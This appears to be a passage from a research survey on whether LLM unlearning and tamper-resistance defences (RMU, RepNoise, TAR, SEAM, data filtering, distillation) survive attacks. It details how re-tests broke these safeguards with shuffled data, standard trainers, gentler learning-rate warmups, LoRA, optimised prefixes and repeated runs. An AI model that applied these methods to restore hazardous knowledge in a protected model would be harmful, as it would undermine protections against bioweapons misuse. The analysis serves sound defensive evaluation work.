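The image experiments also test memory of particular pictures, which is narrower than knowledge of biology. Evaluators can make the same comparison in language models mainly when the facts came from fine-tuning, because they then need to repeat only the fine-tuning, without the forget set, as Yoon and colleagues did with TOFU. But testing on facts learned this way can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

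### When practice questions give away the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Zhili Feng and colleagues, challenges the assumption that training and test facts are independent. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of its 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

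Phi-1.5 had no hidden knowledge of these people to recover, so it must have picked up regularities that the questions share. For example, a person's name may make one country more likely, or the correct options may share a recognisable style. If an evaluator had applied the same training to an unlearned model, some of the improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

This is a sound objection to any multiple-choice relearning test that lacks a control, especially tests on TOFU. It is less damaging to tests that included one. In Deeb and Roger's birthday test, the never-taught model scored only 31.2%, so training on T taught little about V. In Yoon and colleagues' test, which required exact names, the reference model produced none.

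Deeb and Roger had no such reference for facts from pretraining, because every version of Llama 3 8B they could start from had already learned them. Xiao and colleagues' results partly fill this gap. Their best method preserved almost all of the model's general ability, yet training that model on 80% of the biology questions raised its accuracy on the rest by only 3.6 points. If the questions in T revealed many of the answers in V, this model should have gained from them too. Unlearning may also have made the model worse at learning biology, so the comparison is weaker than one with a true reference. Still, leaked cues are unlikely to explain RMU's 23-point gain on the same questions.

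### Could a prefix contain the answers?

Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompts. Their target is the optimised prefix with which Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's WMDP-Bio accuracy to almost 54%. The prefix was 100 tokens long, and the model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues compare how much information such a prefix can hold with how much the correct answers would require, taking 55% accuracy on 1,300 questions:

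$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits},\qquad 1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55= 1{,}430\ \text{bits}$$

The prefix has room for the answers, so they consider it unclear whether it revived the model's knowledge or supplied new information.

The second figure is too high, because a model gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing. By Fano's inequality, 55% accuracy could take as little as 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total, which would easily fit in the prefix.

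But capacity only sets an upper limit on what a text can contain. A hundred-token soup recipe has the same capacity as a prefix of that length, yet it contains no virology. For the prefix to supply the answers, the search must have encoded them in it, and the model must have been able to read them out and match each one to the right question.

The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so the examples themselves could not have provided hundreds of other answers. Those could have come from the unlearned model, in which case it still had the knowledge. They could also have come from the original model, because the search rewarded prefixes that made the unlearned model's internal activations resemble the original's. This could have brought in outside information, but probably not much, because the search compared the two models on only a few texts, and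 the original's activations on those texts would have had to reveal the answers to questions about quite different topics.

Feng and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one copy on the WMDP-Bio test until it had memorised the answers, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a prefix. Placing the prefix before the test questions raised the ordinary copy's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

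The search had access to a model that could answer every question correctly, so some of the answers may have passed into the prefix. But the result would look much the same if the prefix had only helped the ordinary copy use knowledge it already had. That copy started with some knowledge, and in Che and colleagues' tests, prompts raised even the original model's score, though only by 5 points.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by training the first copy to memorise randomly chosen wrong answers, then searching for a prefix as before. If the prefix led the ordinary copy to give those same wrong answers, including on questions outside the search, the prefix would have to contain them. If it instead raised accuracy on the true answers, it would be drawing on knowledge the ordinary copy already had. Running the original search without the original model would also help, and would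 better represent an attacker who can download only the unlearned version.

Until someone does this, the prefix result is weak evidence of what RMU left in the weights. The case against RMU doesn't depend on it, because Łucki and colleagues recovered about as much by editing the model's activations, without a prefix or the original model.

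## Why did claims of resistance to thousands of training steps fail on re-testing?

RMU's designers never said that it would stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded model. In 2024 two other teams tried to do this with RepNoise and TAR, both of which appeared in Che and colleagues' comparison. RepNoise's team reported resistance to 10,000 harmful training examples, and TAR's team reported resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps. When outsiders repeated the tests with small changes, both defences often failed.

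### RepNoise and its noise term

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who downloads a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tunes it on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The attack succeeds once the model's harmfulness score passes a threshold set by the defender. The defence has to make the attack take more training steps than the attacker has the resources to run. It also has to work against harmful examples that the developer did not train on, and leave the model useful and trainable for harmless purposes.

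This is closer to refusal training than to capability removal, but RepNoise tries to get there by removing the information that harmful answers depend on. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term, $\ell_{\text{stability}}$, is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text. The middle term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, layer by layer. The last term, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, is the prediction loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

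The noise term is there because gradient ascent alone can leave most of the information about harmful text in the activations. The output can't depend on the input more than the activations in between do. If those activations are pure noise, they contain no information about the harmful text for fine-tuning to use.

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. A classifier then rated the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives the average ratings after the 10,000-example attacks.

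| Model | Before attack | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Defence without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

As Qi and colleagues summarise the claim, a model protected by RepNoise consistently refuses over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 examples. They add that RepNoise's designers had acknowledged it could fail at even higher learning rates.

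### TAR and its simulated attackers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) mainly to the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. The attacker in its threat model has unrestricted access to the weights and can fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, but can't use a significant fraction of the computing power used for pretraining.

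TAR starts with an unlearning method called Random Mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token and pushes the activations for hazardous text toward those vectors. This step alone gives little protection against fine-tuning. In a later round of experiments, it lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then raised accuracy to an average of 61.6%.

The second stage trains the model against simulated attacks. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, checks how well the attack worked, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would work less well. With $\theta$ for those weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, the objective is

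$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model does badly on hazardous text. The retain loss protects the model's predictions and activations on other text. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would affect the result of 64 further steps would take far too much compute, so the program instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

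The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens. They rejected a more obvious candidate, the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, because the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack quickly recovered. In one 1,000-step test with the entropy loss, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. Against an older unlearning method, LLMU, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where knowledge often returns.

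The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. The attacks differed in data, learning rate, batch size and other settings. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent and pre-attack accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | Average after 28 attacks | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
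| No defence | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 57.7 | 65.8 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| TAR | 24.0 | 31.3 | 54.9 |

TAR lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects by 12 points, but its accuracy on hazardous biology stayed close to chance. Accuracy on chemistry and computer security was similar, averaging 27.6% and 29.5% after the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that tamper resistance was a tractable problem.

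In Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, TAR did not withstand the two attacks, out of 28, that used LoRA. Its training for biology had simulated only full fine-tuning attacks. They expected that future work could easily fix this, because they had fixed a similar problem before. An attack that combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence had restored accuracy to 58.7%. After they added a related attack to the simulations, the same attack restored accuracy to only 29.7%. Average accuracy across all the test attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the benefit extended somewhat beyond the added attack, but an attacker can still choose one that was not simulated.

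### The same attacks, run five times

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published a re-evaluation of both defences. They tested the protected models that the two teams had released and stayed within the original threat models, so they tried only fine-tuning. At first they also used the teams' own code, data and settings. Their only change was to run each attack five times, shuffling the training data differently each time.

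RepNoise's original test code presented the examples in a fixed order, so every repeat gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with shuffling turned off. When they turned it on, the worst of the five runs at each of the two higher learning rates produced a model almost as harmful as the original model after it was attacked.

The re-test of TAR repeated three full fine-tuning attacks of 1,000 steps each on biology text from the forget set. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, not far below the model's accuracy before unlearning. The published figures were genuine measurements and all fell within the range of the new runs, but each showed only one of the results the attack could produce.

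An attacker who trains for 1,000 steps at a batch size of 64 processes 64,000 samples. Tamirisa and colleagues' main biology forget set has 7,558, so the model would see each one about eight times. Some of the regained accuracy could therefore be new learning. The claim of resistance still fails, because Tamirisa and colleagues had said that an attacker with this data would not succeed against TAR. Qi and colleagues also largely restored accuracy by fine-tuning on biology text from the retain set, which makes it more likely that much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

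### A fault in the original test

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data, and found out why they had missed this. The software that fed text to the model used a default random seed instead of the ones they had chosen. This unintentionally made the test easier, because the attacks presented data only in orders that TAR had already encountered during its simulated attacks.

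After correcting the fault, the researchers repeated one 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, and then the runs began to differ. The researchers shortened the test attacks to 500 steps, ran each one three times and reported a new average of 35.2% for biology. The 2024 abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had claimed resistance to thousands of steps, but the abstract of the published conference version claims hundreds.

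The 500-step plateau also helps explain why TAR resisted tampering best in Che and colleagues' comparison. The fine-tuning attacks there lasted at most 50 steps, so they would have ended long before TAR's resistance became unreliable.

### A standard trainer and a gentler start

Each team had written its own trainer, the program that carries out the fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the main settings the same. The trainers still differed in some details, such as which tokens counted toward the loss. With the Hugging Face trainer, RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended model, and the attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently.

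Defenders can easily overlook a weak trainer because a bug that makes an attack fail looks just like a successful defence. They have little reason to search for the bug, while an attacker whose run fails has a strong reason to look for it.

Qi and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the updates are during training. One original attack on TAR increased the learning rate over the first 30 steps and then held it constant. Its results varied widely between runs, and it sometimes failed. The new version took 100 steps to reach the same rate and then gradually reduced it, a common schedule for fine-tuning. This attack was much more stable and succeeded consistently, especially with the standard trainer.

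A likely explanation is that large early updates can push a model into a state that is hard to recover from with further training. TAR favors this kind of failure because it adjusts the model so that the first 64 steps of a simulated attack go badly. Starting with smaller updates may avoid the problem. Qi and colleagues changed both the beginning and the end of the schedule, so their experiment can't show which change mattered more. Either way, some of TAR's apparent resistance came from unstable attacks and disappeared when the attacker trained more carefully.

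Researchers who re-tested TAR also confirmed that LoRA fine-tuning largely breaks it, and noted that the original paper does not emphasise this failure in its claims. They also found problems with how the TAR-trained model responded to a different prompt format and with its general abilities.

### Why attackers benefit from repeated tries

An average or a single run describes a typical attempt, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run an attack many times, keep the best model and delete the others. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is

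$$1-(1-p)^5$$

| Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that at least one of five succeeds | Average number of runs until a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 10 |
| 20% | 67% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 97% | 2 |

A defence that stops four out of five attempts therefore fails two times out of three against an attacker who tries five times. The formula understates the danger, because a real attacker would change the settings after a failure instead of repeating the same attack. But it also assumes that the attacker can tell which run worked. That is easy with a public multiple-choice test such as WMDP, but someone without expertise may find it hard to judge whether a model's detailed answers about biology are correct.

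The same calculation shows that a few failed attacks are weak evidence of resistance. If an evaluator runs an attack five times and it fails every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, since five failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 10% with the same confidence would take 29 failures in a row. Many papers report only one run per setting, and a single failure rules out only success rates above 95%.

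Averaging across attacks hides failures in a similar way. Suppose 26 of the 28 attacks on TAR had left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 28%, while the two LoRA attacks had fully restored it to 70%. The average would be 31.0%, close to the 31.3% that Tamirisa and colleagues reported. Their corrected results still average three runs of each attack, although an attacker would keep the best of the three.

### How much a broken defence can still be worth

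Qi and colleagues credit the teams behind the two defences with early progress on a hard problem. They accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions may be more durable.

If a defence reduces an attack's success rate from 100% to 20%, the attacker needs five runs on average instead of one. TAR also makes each run longer. Attacks on most other methods in Che and colleagues' study worked within a few dozen steps, while an attack on TAR usually needs at least several hundred.

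These increases are large in relative terms, but they start from a very low base. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so five such runs would still be cheap. They leave open whether obtaining suitable training data would be a more serious obstacle.

TAR may be more useful for preventing users from restoring hazardous knowledge by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts, as an ordinary user might. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, economics is just one harmless subject, far from biology, and a hospital's records would be a harder case. When TAR resists an attack, the model's other abilities also suffer, so an ordinary user whose data happens to include some hazardous text could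 end up with a much worse model.

### Outside tests of later defences

Researchers have proposed many more defences since 2024. Some simulate attacks, as TAR does, while others, such as SEAM (2025), try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. Each step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else.

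Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM in 2026, along with RepNoise, TAR and two other defences, Vaccine and Booster. They applied each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned the protected models to comply with harmful requests, and had another model judge the answers.

| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 76.6% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% |
| SEAM | 73.4% |
| Booster | 71.8% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% |
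| TAR | 50.4% |

TAR did best, but the attacked model still gave harmful answers to half the requests. RepNoise and SEAM made almost no difference. These results concern refusal, so they don't show how well the defences would prevent removed knowledge from returning. Kuo and colleagues trained the protected models themselves, and in their main experiments TAR's simulated attacks lasted only 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. TAR's designers had found that shorter simulations give weaker protection, so the original version might have done somewhat better.

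In broader, systematic stress tests, Hossain and colleagues also found current defences of this kind largely unsuccessful. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described tamper-resistant training as promising but hard to make robust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evaluators still struggle to measure reliably how robust such safeguards are.

The encouraging results for newer unlearning methods such as MCU, JensUn and RepSelect come from the teams that designed them. These results may still be right, but TAR's first results also came from its designers' own tests. SpecDef's designers were more cautious and published an attack on their own method.

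### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps

Casper and colleagues write that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But the best resistance Casper and colleagues know of in tests by other researchers is several hundred fine-tuning steps, even for methods built to withstand tampering. Defences that survive longer attacks tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

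The two figures use different units, so the gap between them is hard to measure. At a batch size of 32, training once on 10,000 examples takes 313 steps, so RepNoise's original claim could also be described as resistance to several hundred steps. That claim failed more because of the order of the data and the choice of trainer than because of the length of the attack. TAR's designers counted steps from the beginning and later reduced their claim from thousands to hundreds, so the difference is real in that case.

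Casper and colleagues suggest that the simulated attacks used to train these defences are too similar, and that training against a more varied set might give broader protection. They also raise the possibility that no method applied after pretraining can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. If so, developers would have to keep the material out of the training data.

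## Does leaving the material out of training withstand stronger attackers?

Most unlearning methods failed because fine-tuning uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights. If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach the model that material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and training settings and differed only in their training text, so any difference in what they know should come from filtering that text.

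### Filtering 550 billion tokens of text

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web pages. The last 50 billion, called the annealing data, were half web pages and half academic and instructional text. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text to reach the same total.

The first filter is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidate terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. The blocklist flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. The second filter, a small classifier called ModernBERT, checks the flagged documents and clears some of them. It rejects a document if it estimates more than about a 1% probability that any part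 is relevant.

The "strong filter" uses only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" treats the pretraining documents the same way but adds the classifier for the annealing documents, of which it removed 4.96%. Even the most thorough use of the classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

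Much of the removed text was probably harmless. The blocklist includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

The filter also suited the test unusually well because its terms came from the collection of papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. A developer filtering out real weapons knowledge might have no such collection to start from.

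### What the models knew before any attack

O'Brien and colleagues used two versions of WMDP-Bio, both revised because models can guess many of the original answers from the options alone. One has 868 multiple-choice questions, and the other has 1,076 fill-in-the-answer questions whose prompts don't list the options. The scoring program measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusts for length and picks the highest. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

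| Model | Multiple choice | Fill in the answer | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier used in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The strong filter lowered fill-in accuracy to chance and reduced MMLU accuracy by less than 2 points, but multiple-choice accuracy stayed about 10 points above chance. On the full, original WMDP-Bio test, the strong filter lowered accuracy only from 52.8% to 39.9%, while RMU brought Zephyr-7B down to 31.2%. RMU would therefore appear to remove more if one compared only these scores, which were measured without an attack.

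The filtered models might have scored lower only because filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap remained.

A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model had learned little of the material. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the original test. Its fill-in score was 11 points above chance, compared with 21 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size. The fill-in test therefore has a range of only 11 points for measuring the effects of filtering and of attacks on filtered models.

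### Attacks that leave the weights alone

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues' table lists as representation rerouting (RR). Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters at six layers to make the activations for hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction. A second version, CB+LAT, adds simulated attacks on the activations, as RMU+LAT does.

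The simplest attacker put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt. The filtered models then leaked less than the unfiltered model but more than the circuit-broken ones. Another attacker used 32 questions to search for a prefix that would raise accuracy on other questions. Against this second attack, filtering did better on average than circuit breaking.

A third attacker changed the activations at five layers, again using 32 questions to find changes that would also help the model answer other questions. Filtering held up better than circuit breaking on the fill-in test. On the multiple-choice test, the attack worked surprisingly well against filtered models, and CB+LAT resisted it better. This was the only tampering test in which a filtered model was not the most resistant. The researchers suspect that the model learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That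 seems likely, because a model can't learn much biology from 32 questions, and real knowledge should have raised the fill-in score too.

An experiment with false information supports the same conclusion. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-set papers to be wrong and mixed the results into the annealing data, hoping to make the models harder to teach. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio often went up. False papers can't teach correct answers, so the models had probably become better at exploiting cues in the questions. Fine-tuning on real biology papers may raise accuracy partly for the same reason.

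### Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

The strongest attacker had the WMDP-Bio forget set, which contains 24,453 papers on the subject of the test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on it for two passes, or about 305 million tokens, with up to 10,000 steps at a batch size of 16. They made two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. According to the longer 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance*, the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. This was far more training than it took to break any unlearning method described so far, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text used to train the model.

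EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning raised WMDP-Bio accuracy for every model, but that the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered one. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning.

EleutherAI calls a filtered model tamper-resistant if it stays below the baseline after the attack. By that standard, the strongly filtered model could rise from 24.4% to 36% on the fill-in test, losing almost all of the filter's benefit, and still count as resistant. "Resists 10,000 steps" therefore means only that the attack did not fully close the gap to the baseline, and accuracy may still have risen above chance. The size of the improvement matters as much as whether the models stayed below the baseline, but the researchers present these results as curves and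 don't list the final scores.

The comparison with circuit breaking is still useful because it includes a control that most relearning studies lack. The filtered model is close to a model retrained without the material, so its progress shows roughly how fast the papers can teach the subject to a model that doesn't know it. The circuit-broken model recovered much faster on the same papers, so most of what it regained must already have been in its weights. The comparison isn't exact, because the filter also removed a lot of other text.

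The result was even clearer for benign fine-tuning, in which the researchers repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' accuracy did not rise, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This may matter more than the 10,000-step result to a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, because a filtered model has no hidden weapons-related knowledge that ordinary training could accidentally restore.

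The researchers also tried attacking with some of the text they had filtered out, the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had scored as most relevant. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised accuracy less than the WMDP papers did. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who could collect everything the filter removed would probably do better.

The reported results average the four attack runs, all of which used the same learning rate, whereas an attacker would keep the best run. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start was one of the changes that made attacks on TAR succeed, and it also made attacks more stable and slightly more effective in the experiment with false papers. However, TAR trained the model to make attacks go wrong, and filtering does not. A better attack might therefore teach a filtered model faster, but it is less likely to make the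 defense collapse suddenly.

### How this compares with earlier attacks

O'Brien and colleagues list the largest fine-tuning attacks in earlier work on hazardous biology. The table shows some of their figures. The last column is steps multiplied by batch size, an estimate of how many samples the model could have processed. This estimate may be too high for some studies, because the largest batch and the longest run were not always part of the same attack.

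| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Samples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
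| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The attack on the filtered models was the largest by every measure except batch size. It ran for ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR but processed only 2.5 times as many samples. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss may also have been extensive, but OpenAI did not publish comparable numbers.

The table shows how long each team trained, not how long each defence lasted. Łucki and colleagues' longest run was 3,000 steps, but they needed only 15 to undo RMU. For Tamirisa and colleagues, the table gives the corrected attack length of 500 steps, although their original tests of TAR ran for up to 5,000.

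### How large is the advantage over unlearning?

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering is more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after pretraining. That figure depends on which methods they compared it with. They chose circuit breaking because they understood Che and colleagues to have found it the most tamper-resistant method. Circuit breaking had the best summary score in that study, but that score measures accuracy before any attack. Under tampering, it regained 40 points, more than RMU did. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute, was hard to use and damaged general abilities.

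Other researchers have compared filtering with RMU and found a smaller advantage for filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attack that fine-tunes all of a model's weights on an equal mixture of forget-set and retain-set text. It measures how much training each model needs to predict the forget-set text as accurately as a model trained without any filter. The RMU model needed at most 50 steps, or 13 million forget-set tokens. A strictly filtered model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, about seven times as much.

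These steps were very large, at 260,000 forget-set tokens each. O'Brien and colleagues' attack would take about 3,000 steps to process 92 million tokens, so the same resistance could be reported as 350 steps or as 3,000. The filtered model in this test also caught up completely, after less than a third of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the teams used different models, and one measured prediction loss while the other measured test answers.

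The advantage is smaller still in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tests models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to restore the unfiltered model's performance after document filtering as after RMU. Filtering individual tokens raised this to 3 times when training skipped the loss on unwanted tokens, so that the model read them but did not learn to predict them. It rose to 13 times when the filter deleted those tokens.

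In the same experiments, larger models took less fine-tuning to restore, relative to their pretraining compute, whichever protection they had. RMU weakened faster than filtering as models grew, so filtering's relative advantage increased. If both trends continue, filtering will remain the better choice for large models but will become easier to undo relative to pretraining compute. But models with 1.8 billion parameters are very small by current standards, and the trends may not hold at larger sizes.

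*Beyond Data Filtering* introduces SGTM, a pretraining method meant to improve on filtering when the data labels are unreliable. It is designed to confine unwanted knowledge to a chosen part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. SGTM withstood the attack for 350 steps, the same as strict filtering. But the model was also somewhat worse at general text, and a further check suggests that this accounts for part of its resistance. In the later stages of the attack, it behaved like a model trained with a weak filter.

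*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining. At every model size tested, this more than doubled the fine-tuning needed to restore the capability, compared with either filtering alone or RMU, with limited damage to other abilities. The result comes from the method's designers, and outsiders have not yet tested it as they tested TAR.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

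A developer who already has a finished model may not want to filter the data and start again. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, describes a possible compromise. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a new model, called the student, from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that unlearning has hidden but not erased can therefore reach the student only through those outputs.

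Lee and colleagues used GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt to unlearn Korean in one set of experiments and multiplication and division in the other, then distilled the unlearned models into students. They fine-tuned both the unlearned models and the students to restore the removed ability, and compared the results with those of a fully retrained model. The students behaved like the unlearned models before this attack, but they relearned the ability substantially more slowly, while the unlearned models recovered it quickly.

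Much of the teacher's hidden knowledge evidently does not transfer to a student that copies only its behaviour. The result also suggests that methods such as RMU, which only hide knowledge and fail on their own, can still produce a suitable teacher if they hide the knowledge well enough. If the teacher's outputs still contain traces of the subject, the student may learn from them.

As O'Brien and colleagues note, the evidence comes from small models, with at most 500 million parameters, and short attacks of at most 500 steps. Korean and arithmetic are also easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than hazardous virology is from ordinary medicine. Developers still have to train a new model, although they can wait until the first one is finished to choose what to remove.

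### Giving the model the missing document

Filtering limits what a model learns in training but doesn't keep the same material out of its prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from abstracts in the forget set. The closed-book prompt contained only the question, and the open-book prompt also contained the abstract with the answer.

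The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book questions and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book ones. A person who has the right document can therefore use a filtered model to interpret it without training the model further. The same applies to a model connected to a search tool, if the tool finds the document. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to a search that always succeeds, with no irrelevant or misleading results.

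It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. The researchers note in the 2025 version that someone with a working search tool could find and read the material without a model. They also describe the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. If so, a correct answer shows only that the model can read the abstract. But they asked Claude for difficult questions that required solid background knowledge, so how hard the questions are is uncertain. A more informative test would have the model combine several papers or find a mistake in a plan, tasks where someone without training would need more help.

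Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely closed this gap. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's activations whenever the text is about the hazardous subject, wherever the information comes from, so the model answered badly even with the abstract in the prompt. The combination also resisted attacks that used example questions or altered activations better than filtering alone.

None of the defences, including this one, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Such an attacker may not need biology papers for the fine-tuning, since fine-tuning on WikiText alone was enough to disable circuit breaking. For downloaded weights, then, circuit breaking mainly protects against people who don't train the model.

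A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness of filtering to its advantage by letting only trusted researchers connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive papers.

### Why filtering suits facts better than tendencies

Filtering works much less well when it targets a tendency, such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. GPT-4o rated their answers to 250 harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more successful compliance.

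| Attack | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Optimised prefix | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Altered activations | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model looked perfect when it was not attacked. It was no better than the unfiltered model after about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning, and it was worse when given examples in the prompt.

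The proposed explanation is that precise knowledge and general tendencies come from different amounts of data. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without them can't infer it from the rest of the data. Compliance doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model that can write fluently and follow instructions already has nearly everything it needs to comply, and a few examples are enough to train it to give the right kind of answer. In the biology test, 16 answered questions also supplied the right format, but they did not contain the answers to the other questions.

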